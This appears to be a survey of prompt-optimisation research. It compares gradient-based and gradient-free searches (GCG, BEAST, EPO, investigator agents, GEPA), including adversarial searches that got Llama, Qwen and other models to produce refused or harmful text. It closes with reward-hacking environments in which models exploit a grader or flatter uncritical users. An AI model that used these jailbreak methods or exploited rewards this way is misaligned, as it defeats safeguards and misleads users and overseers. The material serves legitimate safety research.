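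Tuning can also determine which method does better in a comparison. The strongest published method in the random-token test had a loss of 4.02 on new targets with its usual settings, and 2.45 after a program tuned them. If a researcher tunes only one of two methods, the result may show little about how much the gradient helps.

Changing which prompts count can even reverse a result. GCG did far worse than EPO in Graham and colleagues' test, which excluded unreadable prompts and let GCG keep only one prompt at a time. *ADAPT* describes a test that allowed unreadable prompts, in which GCG kept six prompts and did better than EPO on 63% of features.

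### Steps, passes and seconds

Compute is harder to equalise because researchers count it in different units. Suppose two searches reach the same loss, and each scores 20 candidates per step. The search that uses the gradient takes 100 steps and the other takes 110, but each gradient step also needs a backward pass, which takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes.

| What the researcher counts | With gradient | Without gradient | Cheaper search |
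|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 110 | With gradient |
| Forward passes | 2,100 | 2,200 | With gradient |
| All passes, counting a backward pass as two | 2,300 | 2,200 | Without gradient |

The gap can be wider when measured in seconds, because a GPU can score many candidates at once but has to compute the gradient separately. If scoring a batch takes 0.10 seconds and computing the gradient takes 0.05, the gradient search takes 15 seconds and the search without gradients takes 11.

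The gradient accounts for less of the arithmetic as the batch grows. Computing it, including the forward pass it starts from, takes about 13% of the arithmetic with 20 candidates and about 0.6% with 512.

Searches in which a language model writes the candidates need another unit of measurement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gives 4.0 GPU-hours for a GCG run, but GPU-hours leave out the main cost of OPRO, which is paying for calls to a commercial model. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) compares such searches by how many times each one tests a prompt on an example. These counts are approximate, since one method can exceed its limit, another may stop early, and the estimate for a third excludes the calls that write its prompts.

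Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, attacked the larger cost, which is scoring. They kept GCG's gradient and used a small model, GPT-2, to discard most of the candidates before the main model scored them:

1. GPT-2 scores all the candidates, and the main model scores a small random sample of them.
2. The search compares how the two models rank that sample. The agreement score α is 1 for identical rankings, about 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for opposite ones.
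3. The search keeps the (1 − α) × B / R candidates that GPT-2 rates best, where B is the batch size and R is a setting that controls how many to discard.
4. The main model scores the candidates that remain, and the search picks the best one it has scored, including those in the random sample.

With 512 candidates, an R of 8 and an agreement of 0.75, the search keeps 16 candidates. If the random sample had 32 candidates, the main model would score at most 48 instead of 512.

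In safety tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, scoring fewer candidates cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a 3.5-fold speed-up, and cut the arithmetic fivefold. The success rate rose from 69% to 81%, possibly because the extra randomness helped the search avoid getting stuck. These figures show that removing the backward pass would have saved little time at that batch size compared with scoring fewer candidates.

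### Four searches for the same features

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins compared GCG, BEAST, EPO and their own hybrid method on 486 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. They chose 81 features from each of six layers, both common and rare, including some that respond to one word and others that respond to whole passages. For each feature, each method searched for a text that activated it as strongly as possible at the last token.

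The prompts had 10 tokens, except EPO's, which had 8 to 15. A run took about 80 seconds on one A40 GPU. The candidate counts below follow from the settings.

| Method | Steps | Prompts kept | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 | 6 | 9,600 |
| EPO | 50 | 6 | 9,600 |
| BEAST | 10 | 128 | About 41,000 |
| ADAPT | 25, after a beam search | 10 to 20 | 8,000 to 16,000, plus the beam search |

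BEAST took the fewest steps but scored over four times as many candidates as GCG. However, its prompts were shorter for most of the search. The next table gives the share of features on which the row's method found a stronger activation than the column's method.

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG's advantage over BEAST came from the earlier layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. The two methods also tended to fail on different features, so a search that combines them can succeed on features where one alone would fail. EPO was at a disadvantage because it also optimized for fluency, which did not count towards the score.

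These results support the hybrid, but they are weaker evidence about the gradient. GCG can revise any token, whereas BEAST only adds tokens at the end, so GCG might have won even with a poor shortlist. Cardoso and colleagues did not test their hybrid without its gradient-guided swaps, so its lead could come from the beam search at the start, the separate groups of prompts or the swaps sampled from the model.

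The results also depend heavily on luck. In a test on 50 mostly difficult features, GCG was run three times from each of two starting prompts. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same start was 20% of the strongest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. The start written by the model beat the one made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. These two starts were chosen because they were the best and worst of the six in the main test, so an ordinary pair would probably differ less.

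Cardoso and colleagues also checked whether stronger activations meant more recognisable prompts. Three raters, including one of the researchers, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched real examples). GCG's prompts got higher ratings when their activations were stronger (a correlation of 0.65). Adding a fluency term to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, but the hybrid's prompts rated significantly higher. The raters also saw an explanation of each feature, so a good rating does not mean someone could have identified the feature from the prompt alone.

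### Where the useful swaps were

Cardoso and colleagues then tested the gradient's ranking more directly. They made 128 new one-token changes to each of the prompts that GCG had passed through during its search for 50 features. Half of the replacement tokens came from GCG's shortlist, which they extended to the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates at each position. The other half came from the model's own next-token predictions. They recorded which changes strengthened the activation and the gradient's rank for each new token.

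Successful swaps were spread almost evenly through the shortlist, so a token ranked near 1,000th was about as likely to help as one near the top. The gradient can still help by selecting the shortlist, which covers only the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Suppose that 10% of the shortlisted swaps improve the prompt, whatever their rank, but only 1% of swaps from the whole vocabulary do. A random draw from the shortlist would then be ten times as likely to help as one from the whole vocabulary, even though the order within the shortlist would be worthless.

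Two other results suggest that the ranking is somewhat informative. When the researchers drew tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from better-ranked tokens. Within the shortlist, improvements were spread nearly evenly across the ranks, but the largest ones came disproportionately from the top. GCG keeps only the best candidate in each batch, so a few large improvements can matter more than many small ones.

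Among the swaps sampled from the model, many of the improvements came from the top of the gradient's ranking. A second cluster of improvements, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, came from the very bottom, so GCG would never have shortlisted them.

The size of that second cluster is hard to interpret because a model does not sample evenly across the gradient's ranking. If it often proposes punctuation, and punctuation usually ranks near the bottom, many improvements will turn up there even if each swap is unlikely to help. The cluster shows that good swaps exist outside the shortlist, but not that they are more common there than on it.

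All of this concerns activations, and the gradient may help more or less with target likelihood. A feature can respond strongly to one word and barely to anything else, so a search may get little guidance until it finds that word. Target likelihood usually changes at least slightly with every token in the prompt, so the search gets more guidance.

### Using a predicted gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's likelihood score but replaces its gradient with an estimate. The estimate comes from a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activity, fitted on recordings of both for many prompts. During the search, the formula needs only a forward pass through the first part of the model. GCG uses the predicted gradient to make its shortlists and still computes the true loss of each candidate.

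The tests of the method used three models and two sets of requests that a model should refuse. The searches were short, with 25 steps and 64 shortlisted tokens per position. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | 320 requests, true gradient | 320 requests, predicted | 100 requests, true gradient | 100 requests, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
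| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

None of the differences is large enough to rule out chance, and the search with predicted gradients ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. That speed-up is surprisingly large, because removing the gradient computation can double the speed only if it took at least half the time, and Zhao, Zheng and colleagues found that scoring takes most of the time. The discrepancy may come from the batch size or from how efficiently each program runs its passes, so another implementation might gain much less.

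The formula also has to be refitted for each model and type of request. For the larger set, Ciosek and colleagues used 16,640 examples, each of which needed a true gradient. A 25-step search with true gradients takes 25 backward passes, so the formula saves backward passes overall only after about 666 searches.

The predicted gradients were probably quite rough. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, the similarity between the predicted and true directions was between 0.33 and 0.43, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. These errors did much more harm when the method didn't score alternatives. When Ciosek and colleagues used the gradient to adjust token vectors directly over ten steps, replacing the true gradient with the predicted one cut the success rate on this model from 72.1% to 18.7%.

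GCG can evidently work with a rough gradient, but the experiment doesn't show how rough it can be. Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline drew a single random text for each request, without searching. Its low success rates, between 1% and 8% on the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, show that searching helps, but not whether GCG would do worse with random shortlists.

### Using random numbers

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, came closest to testing that. They ran 14 search methods on four models of 8 to 26 billion parameters, using 15 requests that a model should refuse and three random seeds for each. Every method searched for prompts that made the same opening phrase likely, and each run was limited to about as much arithmetic as one original GCG run. Two of the methods, PAL and RAL, are the same except that RAL replaces the gradient with random numbers, so its shortlists are random.

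| Method | Average rank out of 14 |
|---|---|
| PAL, a version of GCG that samples candidates slightly differently | About 3 |
| MAC, a version of GCG that combines gradients from successive steps | About 3.5 |
| GCG | About 4.5 |
| RAL, which is PAL with random numbers instead of the gradient | About 5 |

A difference in average rank had to be at least 1.48 to be statistically significant. PAL beat RAL by at least that much, which is good evidence that the gradient helps with target likelihood. But the difference between RAL and GCG was not significant, and PAL's advantage over GCG was nearly as large as its advantage over RAL. A small change in how a search samples its candidates can apparently matter almost as much as using the gradient.

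Ranks don't show how much lower the loss was. PAL could rank several places above RAL by beating it in most runs by a tiny margin, if several similar methods fell in between. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the ranking largely held at smaller compute budgets, and that a lower loss generally went with a higher success rate. The beam searches finished near the bottom, but some stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute they were allowed, so their ranks are weak evidence of how they would perform with the full budget. HotFlip, which relies on the gradient without checking a batch of alternatives, came last by a clear margin.

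*JoPA* (2024) reports a similar test on a smaller problem. It searches for the few words in a prompt whose removal most reduces the likelihood of the model's reply. Choosing the starting set at random instead of by gradient led to worse results, and so did choosing the later changes at random. The search only has to rank the words already in the prompt, which is much easier than ranking a whole vocabulary.

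### When the gradient repays its cost

The gradient should help most when useful swaps are rare but not too rare. Suppose a search tests a batch of 512 candidates per step, and a swap from the gradient's shortlist is three times as likely to improve the prompt as a random one. The table shows the chance that a batch contains at least one improvement.

| Share of random swaps that help | Random candidates | Candidates from the gradient's shortlist |
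|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 14% |

When one swap in 100 helps, both searches nearly always find an improvement, though the gradient search may still find a larger one. When one in 1,000 helps, the gradient almost doubles the chance of progress at each step. This may partly explain why random shortlists do so well in practice, since a large batch makes up for poor proposals as long as improvements are fairly common. It also suggests that the gradient should matter more late in a search, when most of the easy improvements have been found.

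If no single swap helps, ranking single swaps better can't help either. This was probably the case with the two-word passwords in Graham and colleagues' tests.

When the model's weights are available and each step scores hundreds of candidates, computing the gradient adds less than 1% to the arithmetic, so it is worthwhile even if it improves the shortlist only slightly. With small batches, the gradient can add considerable time, and a gradient-free search may make more progress in the same period. The backward pass also needs more memory, which may rule it out for a model that barely fits on the available hardware.

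Even when the gradient takes little compute, there is a good case for sampling some candidates from the model's own predictions, because GCG's shortlist leaves out useful tokens that the gradient ranks low. In the middle row of the table, replacing half the shortlisted candidates with random ones would lower the chance of an improvement from 79% to 64%. Sampled candidates would have to help more often than random ones to make up for that loss, and how often they help when the target is a piece of text is still an open question.

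## What unreadable prompts show

A search that considers only target likelihood often returns a string that no person would write, yet the model replies to it in ordinary sentences. The model may be responding to a few familiar words in the string, or to patterns that people can't see.

### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues looked for prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each of 100 requests from a public set of instructions, then used GCG to search for a replacement for each request that minimised the estimated KL divergence from the original prompt. Many of the results were garbled, and the researchers called them evil twins.

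The table compares some of these prompts with GPT-4's guesses at the original request.

| Original request | Divergence of GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the optimised prompt | Readable words in the optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 | "of stars" |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 | "aerate soil" |
| Identify the associations to the following word: eternity. | 12.9 | 3.9 | "associations", "eternity" |
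| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 | "data model for a driver on a" |

For the request about stars, replies to the original prompt were, on a geometric average, about 80 times less likely after the optimised prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's guess.

GCG beat GPT-4's guess on 92% of the requests when it started from that guess, but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. The readable words in the table are probably left over from GPT-4's guesses.

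Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 of the Vicuna prompts to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original request. Vicuna-7B itself got the top mark on 71 prompts, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62, Claude 3 Sonnet on 54 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. All these prompts had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so leftover words such as "aerate soil" could account for much of the transfer. Testing those words alone would have shown how much the garbled tokens added.

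Another test used the Pythia models, which differ only in size, and started every search from arbitrary tokens. Prompts found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was worse. However, all the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so transfer between them should be easier than usual.

### Structure in the gibberish

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) looked for statistical patterns in garbled prompts. For each of 800 sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, news headlines and company emails, they used GCG to find a 20-token prompt that would make a chat model write that sentence exactly.

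A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rated these prompts about as improbable as random tokens, with an average negative log-probability per token of 11.7, compared with 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for readable prompts. (Cherepanova and Zou label these figures as perplexities, but they appear to be logarithms.) A second measure, based on pairs of neighbouring tokens, gave 13.08 for the garbled prompts, 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for readable prompts, where lower means more predictable. The prompts contained only about 16,000 tokens, while a vocabulary of 32,000 allows a billion pairs, so this measure mostly reflects how often pairs repeated.

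On average, about two of the 20 tokens in a prompt came from the target sentence, but prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", even though neither word appeared in the targets. The models' training data probably included many Wikipedia pages, so these words would make an encyclopedia-like sentence more likely.

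The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of the successful ones from working, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%. The test was strict, since a reply failed if it changed even one word of the target.

### Which tokens matter

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined garbled prompts for 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions, from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories and gave it a vocabulary of whole words so that its prompts would contain no word fragments.

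The evil-twin search ran on 1,200 ordinary prompts for each of the 17 models. Only results with a divergence of 10 or less were kept, which left between 532 and 1,156 per model, so the findings cover only fairly successful searches.

They then deleted each token in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. For the stories model, one optimised prompt was a list of 19 unrelated words and a full stop. The table compares it with the readable original, "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass."

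| Prompt | Largest effect | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Full stop (14.8) | "Tom" (7.7) | "played" (2.1) |
| Optimised | Full stop (16.2) | "Bee" (2.8) | "dancers" (0.7) |

In both readable and optimised prompts, one token usually had a far larger effect than the rest. In the base models, that token was most often punctuation, while nouns were the largest group among the other tokens. The punctuation usually came at the end of the prompt, and a model predicts the next token from the last position. If someone deletes the final full stop, the most likely next token may be a full stop, which changes the whole reply.

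This seems to conflict with *Prompts have evil twins*, in which Melamed and colleagues found that changing a token usually did more damage to a garbled prompt than to a readable one. They took this as evidence that even the strange tokens mattered. But they tested only the first six positions, so they would usually have missed the final token. They also replaced tokens with a marker for unknown text instead of deleting them. The last token may dominate even if many of the earlier ones contribute.

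The effect of word order was less consistent. On the Pythia models, shuffling the tokens changed the effect of nearly every readable prompt more than that of its garbled counterpart, as if word order mattered little in the garbled prompts. But on a Mistral model, the garbled prompt was more sensitive to shuffling in about three-quarters of pairs.

The 2025 study also found that optimised prompts contained more tokens that were rare in the training data. The researchers checked this on Pythia-1.4B and the stories model, whose training data they had. They suggest that models learn rare tokens poorly, which may give those tokens more influence on the search. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. GCG does not favour common words, so it would probably return many rare tokens even if they had no special effect.

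### Inside the model

Melamed and colleagues next tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes optimised prompts from readable ones. At each layer, they recorded the activity at the prompt's last token and ranked the features by how much their averages differed between the two kinds of prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the highest-ranked features.

The probes were highly accurate even with few features. As expected, probes trained to separate one group of readable prompts from another did little better than chance. More surprisingly, probes trained to separate readable prompts from random ones also did little better than chance. If that result holds, the successful probes were detecting something other than gibberish.

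Cherepanova and Zou's results suggest the opposite. In their plot of the last layer's activity in Llama 2, readable, optimised and random prompts formed separate clusters. But the readable prompts all consisted of "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, so they might have clustered together regardless of where the other prompts fell.

A probe can detect a feature that has no influence on the reply. To test this, Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive features to zero, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's ten most likely next tokens. Zeroing these features had a clearly larger effect than zeroing random ones. But at most layers, the effect was about as large for readable prompts as for optimised ones. The experiment therefore gives little support for the idea that garbled prompts work through a separate part of the model.

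The researchers also compared the two kinds of prompt layer by layer. At each layer, they took the activity at the last token and applied the model's final step, which converts activity into next-token probabilities. This gives a rough prediction, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions from each readable prompt and its optimised counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle ones and converged sharply in the last few. In the base models, the predictions tended to differ from the start but also converged near the end. The early similarity in instruction-tuned models may come from chat formatting, which usually ends every prompt with the same tokens.

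The pairs converge late partly because the researchers kept only those with similar outputs. Their difference in the middle layers is more informative, since the search did not require it. However, the final step was trained to decode only the last layer, so it may decode earlier layers incorrectly.

### Whether gradients make prompts unreadable

A prompt search can produce gibberish even without gradients from the model being prompted. GCG uses those gradients, and its prompts are often gibberish, but Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, found equally strange prompts without them. In their method, a small network writes a prompt one token at a time, the main model runs on it, and a reward function scores the result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the small network to write high-reward prompts more often, using gradients of the small network only.

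In one task, the prompt had to make GPT-2 XL turn negative business reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, while keeping their content. One prompt the search found was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

Deng and colleagues then repeated the search, but limited the small network to the 20 most probable tokens at each position, according to a GPT-2 model. The prompts' average perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, and one of the new prompts was "I love my life (". The new prompts also worked less well, and their score for keeping the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. The two searches differed only in the tokens available, so the limit must have caused the change in fluency.

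Searches that use gradients follow the same pattern.

| | No limit or reward for fluency | Some limit or reward for fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from the prompted model | GCG: mostly gibberish | EPO: a range from readable text to gibberish |
| No gradients from the prompted model | RLPrompt: mostly gibberish | RLPrompt with 20 choices per position: fluent text |

Readable prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so a search that ignores readability will almost certainly find an unreadable one, whether or not it uses gradients.

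Banning strange tokens isn't enough to produce readable sentences, because it doesn't control which word follows which. In one version of the evil-twin search, Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, keeping those that appeared in a collection of English text. The new prompts contained fewer special characters and matched the originals about as well as before.

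A search may also return gibberish when a readable prompt would score better. Cherepanova and Zou compared their garbled prompts with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. The garbled prompts made the target more likely on Llama 2, but the plain request did better on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model for all four sources of text. Some of these requests would have been longer than the 20 tokens the search allowed, but an unreadable result still doesn't prove that the model responds best to unreadable text.

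### What an unreadable prompt proves

An unreadable prompt proves that at least one input has the measured effect on a particular model. Anyone with the same model can check this by running the prompt, without knowing how the search found it or why it works.

A prompt needs to be tested on each new model, because it is hard to predict how well it will transfer. Deng and colleagues found that prompts from smaller models usually worked well on larger ones, while prompts from larger models often did badly on smaller ones. This is the opposite of the Pythia result, but the two tests used different measures. Deng and colleagues measured task performance, and a larger model may do well even with a poor prompt. The Pythia test measured how closely the output matched another prompt's output.

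The existence of a prompt is weak evidence that users would type it. At a negative log-likelihood of 11.7 nats per token, Llama 2 gives a typical 20-token garbled prompt a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰², compared with about 10⁻³⁶ for a readable prompt of the same length. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so even if all of them were this improbable, their combined probability would be less than one in 100 billion. These are a model's estimates rather than counts of what people type, but they suggest that nobody would enter such a prompt by accident, though someone who already has the string can paste it in deliberately.

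A matching reply also doesn't show that the model understands the prompt as a person understands the original request. Someone who understands "Name two ways to aerate soil" can tell what would change if "two" became "three", but an evil twin may have no part that corresponds to "two". A better test of understanding would be to make small changes to the garbled prompt and check whether the replies change sensibly. These prompts are fragile, so many would probably fail, although leftover words such as "aerate soil" may well have their usual meaning for the model.

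### Steering vectors and optimised prompts

A prompt can produce the right replies even if it causes quite different activity inside the model than the original prompt does. In the ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) instead searched for prompts that reproduce a chosen pattern of activity.

That pattern came from a steering vector, a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Using one normally requires access to the model's internals while it writes. Akar wanted to know whether a suffix, a piece of text added after the user's request, could have the same effect. His method, ActGCG, keeps GCG's search but changes the score:

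1. Build a steering vector for German by subtracting the model's average activity on English questions and answers from its average activity on German ones, at four layers.
2. Run an English request and add the vector at the formatting tokens between the request and the reply. Record the resulting activity.
3. Search for a 20-token suffix that produces similar activity at those same tokens without the vector.

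The score is the squared distance between the two sets of activity, summed over the formatting tokens and the four layers. Akar then counted how many replies to 30 English requests were in German. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, with the vectors at twice their normal strength.

| What Akar added | Replies in German |
|---|---|
| The original steering vector | 90.0% |
| A suffix found by ActGCG for each request | 86.7% |
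| A suffix found by GCG for each request, with a German opening phrase as the target | 36.7% |
| A vector recovered from all 30 ActGCG suffixes | 80.0% |
| A vector recovered from each request's own suffix | 63.3% |

Three other small models replied in German 97% to 100% of the time when given ActGCG suffixes. Matching activity worked better than raising the likelihood of a German opening, but Akar tried only one opening phrase. With 30 requests, each reply changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points, and most tests used only one random seed.

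The last two rows show the reverse process, in which Akar measured how each suffix changed the model's activity and used that change as a new steering vector. The average of all 30 changes worked better than the individual ones, probably because averaging removed effects specific to one suffix or request. But each search needed the original steering vector to find its suffix, so the recovered vectors were weaker copies of something Akar already had. The method would be useful for creating steering vectors only if it worked with suffixes found in some other way.

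The suffixes themselves are more useful, because a person can type them into a model whose internals they can't access. Akar also tried soft suffixes, which produced German 96.7% of the time on Gemma 2 2B with the steering vector at normal strength, compared with 53.3% for real tokens. But when he replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, none of the replies were in German. Someone who needs a suffix they can type therefore has to search over real tokens from the start.

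A single suffix for many requests was less reliable. Akar optimised one on 20 requests. It produced German on 73.3% of new requests to the same Gemma model, but on only 5% of the original 20 when he moved it to Gemma 2 9B. He then had GPT-5.5 rewrite the suffix as readable text halfway through the search. The resulting suffix worked on 96.7% of the new requests with the smaller model and on all of them with the larger one.

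Akar also started some searches from "Please answer in German", which made little difference to the final success rates. He did not compare the suffixes with the unchanged sentence, so the experiments don't show whether the search works better than simply asking.

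## What readable prompts show

A search selects prompts for their scores, so a clear sentence may raise a score for a different reason from the one a reader would guess. This may be true even when the reason seems obvious, such as when a model starts answering in rhyme after being told to write like a poet.

### A model trained to write prompts

GCG has to start a new search for every target. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a language model, called an investigator, to read a target and write a prompt for it. Most of the computation goes into the training. The trained investigator then wrote only 25 prompts for each new target, where GCG would score thousands, and the researchers kept the prompt that made the target most likely.

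The investigator learns to maximise a score with three terms. Writing q(x | y) for the probability that it writes prompt x when it sees target y:

Score = average of [log P(y | x) − β₁ log q(x | y) + β₂ log P(x)], over the prompts it writes

The first term is the target likelihood. The middle term is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The last term rewards fluency.

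When both weights are 1, the score is highest if q(x | y) equals P(x | y), the probability, by Bayes' rule, that x was the prompt given y. Suppose only two prompts could lead to a target y, and P(y | x) × P(x) is three times as large for the first. The best investigator then writes the first prompt 75% of the time and the second 25%. Without the entropy term, it would write the first prompt every time.

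In their main experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, so fluency counted for much less than in Bayes' rule. But the investigator began as an ordinary language model, which also helped to keep its prompts close to normal text. The training had four stages:

1. **Collect examples.** Give the model under study a million short passages from the web and record how it continues each one.
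2. **Learn to work backwards.** Train the investigator to write the original passage when it sees the continuation.
3. **Favour better prompts.** Have the investigator write five prompts for each of 25,000 targets and compare them in pairs by target likelihood. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on such pairs, then makes the better prompt more likely relative to the worse one.
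4. **Look for different prompts.** Repeat the DPO training several times, each time lowering the score of prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would probably have written. The final investigator picks one of the versions at random whenever it writes a prompt.

The last stage uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. Li and colleagues added it because DPO often taught the investigator to do little more than copy the target into the prompt. This stage penalises prompts that earlier versions of the investigator were likely to write. Suppose a copying prompt gives the target a log-likelihood of −1 and has a log-probability of −20 under earlier versions. A new prompt gives the target only −3 but has a log-probability of −60 under those versions. With the researchers' penalty weight of 0.5, the copying prompt scores −1 + 10 = 9 and the new one scores −3 + 30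 = 27.

One target was a passage about the red panda. After the first round of DPO, the investigator's prompt repeated most of the passage. A later prompt led up to the passage with facts about the animal's size and weight, and another began like a news report about a genetic study.

The next table covers 4,096 targets that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. The likelihoods appear to be averages per token, so values closer to 0 are better.

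| Investigator | Average log-likelihood | Best prompt's log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| DPO, round 1 | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator's average prompt is worse than the average after round 1, but its best prompts are better. This is probably because different targets need different approaches, and a varied set of prompts is more likely to include one that works.

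### How often the investigator succeeded

Li and colleagues also ran two safety tests, in which the investigator looked for prompts that would make Llama 3.1 8B write text it should refuse to write. One test required an exact sentence, and the other required a harmful reply to a request.

| Method | Exact sentence | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator before DPO | 2.6% | 42% |
| Investigator after DPO | 98.8% | 98–100% |
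| All rounds combined | 97.7% | 98% |
| Adaptive Attacks, an earlier method | Not tested | 100% |
| GCG | 57.0% | 56% |

The GCG figures come from an older model, Llama 2, and a different set of test cases, so the table doesn't show that the investigator is better than GCG. Comparing the investigator before and after DPO is fairer, and suggests that training on target likelihood accounts for most of the difference. An automatic grader decided which replies were harmful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes counts harmless replies as harmful.

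The prompts are readable enough to show why many of them succeeded. Most of the examples that target an exact sentence supply that sentence and tell the model to repeat it. They show that the model will copy a harmful sentence on request, which is a much weaker finding than showing that it would write one unasked.

Some of the investigator's skill also came from its training examples. For these tests, the researchers had trained it on real chatbot conversations, which may include attacks that people wrote. When they trained it on artificial conversations instead, it still succeeded on every request to Llama 3.1 8B, but transfer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 0% and transfer to GPT-4o fell from 16% to 8%. When GPT-4o received the prompt as a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), transfer fell from 28% to 0%.

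An investigator can also work from a description of a behaviour instead of an exact text. Li and colleagues gave their investigator common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. The investigator first wrote a reply that would express the misconception, then a prompt for that reply. In the bull example, it wrote a prompt asking which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the animal, and the model replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull to charge.

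After DPO, at least one of the investigator's 25 prompts drew out the misconception in 85.2% of cases, up from 81.7% before. DPO therefore helped much less here than in the safety tests. A separate comparison showed that writing the reply first mattered, since an investigator that optimised prompts directly for the description did no better than one without DPO.

The prompts do not always stay readable. Too many iterations of DPO made the investigator produce gibberish, and some of the later prompts in the safety tests contained misspellings and long runs of repeated words.

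### How GEPA rewrites prompts

A prompt that gets a model to write a chosen text may say little about how the model behaves otherwise. A search that scores prompts by how well the model does at a task can reveal what the task rewards. GEPA works in this way, using a reward in place of target likelihood:

1. Run a model on some training examples with the current prompt and calculate a reward for each reply.
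2. Show another language model the examples, replies and rewards, and ask it for a better prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on a small batch of examples and, if it improves on the old one, on a full validation set.
4. Add successful prompts to a pool, choose one of the best as the next starting point, and repeat.

GEPA can also merge two prompts that descend from the same earlier one. According to *GEPA* (2025), a single rewrite often produced a large improvement.

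The reward does not measure whether the prompt is a good explanation. But a language model writes the prompts as instructions, so an exploit the search finds will usually appear in the prompt as something the model should do.

### Looking for exploits in a reward

Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a project begun in summer 2025 and revised in June 2026. To study reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, they built three environments with deliberate flaws.

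| Environment | Task | Exploit that earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint at a wrong answer | Follow the hint when there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with false or speculative ideas | Agree with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically in the past |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticise the result | Claim that the links are sound, so that the grading model accepts them |

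The researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust models' weights in each environment, and separately used GEPA to write prompts for the same environments. They then compared prompted and trained models that used the exploit about equally often. They checked whether the prompt described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning.

Prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking in what the researchers call "a significant majority of cases". The trained models mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning in all three environments. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to check a user's history, correct users who consulted professionals, and agree with users who followed advice without question. The trained models very rarely mentioned that they treated the two groups differently.

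Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it, which favours the prompts in this comparison. When an exploit takes planning, as it usually does in programming tasks, it is more likely to appear in a trained model's reasoning. Prompts still have an advantage, because someone can read a prompt once, before using the model, while the reasoning appears only as the model handles each new case.

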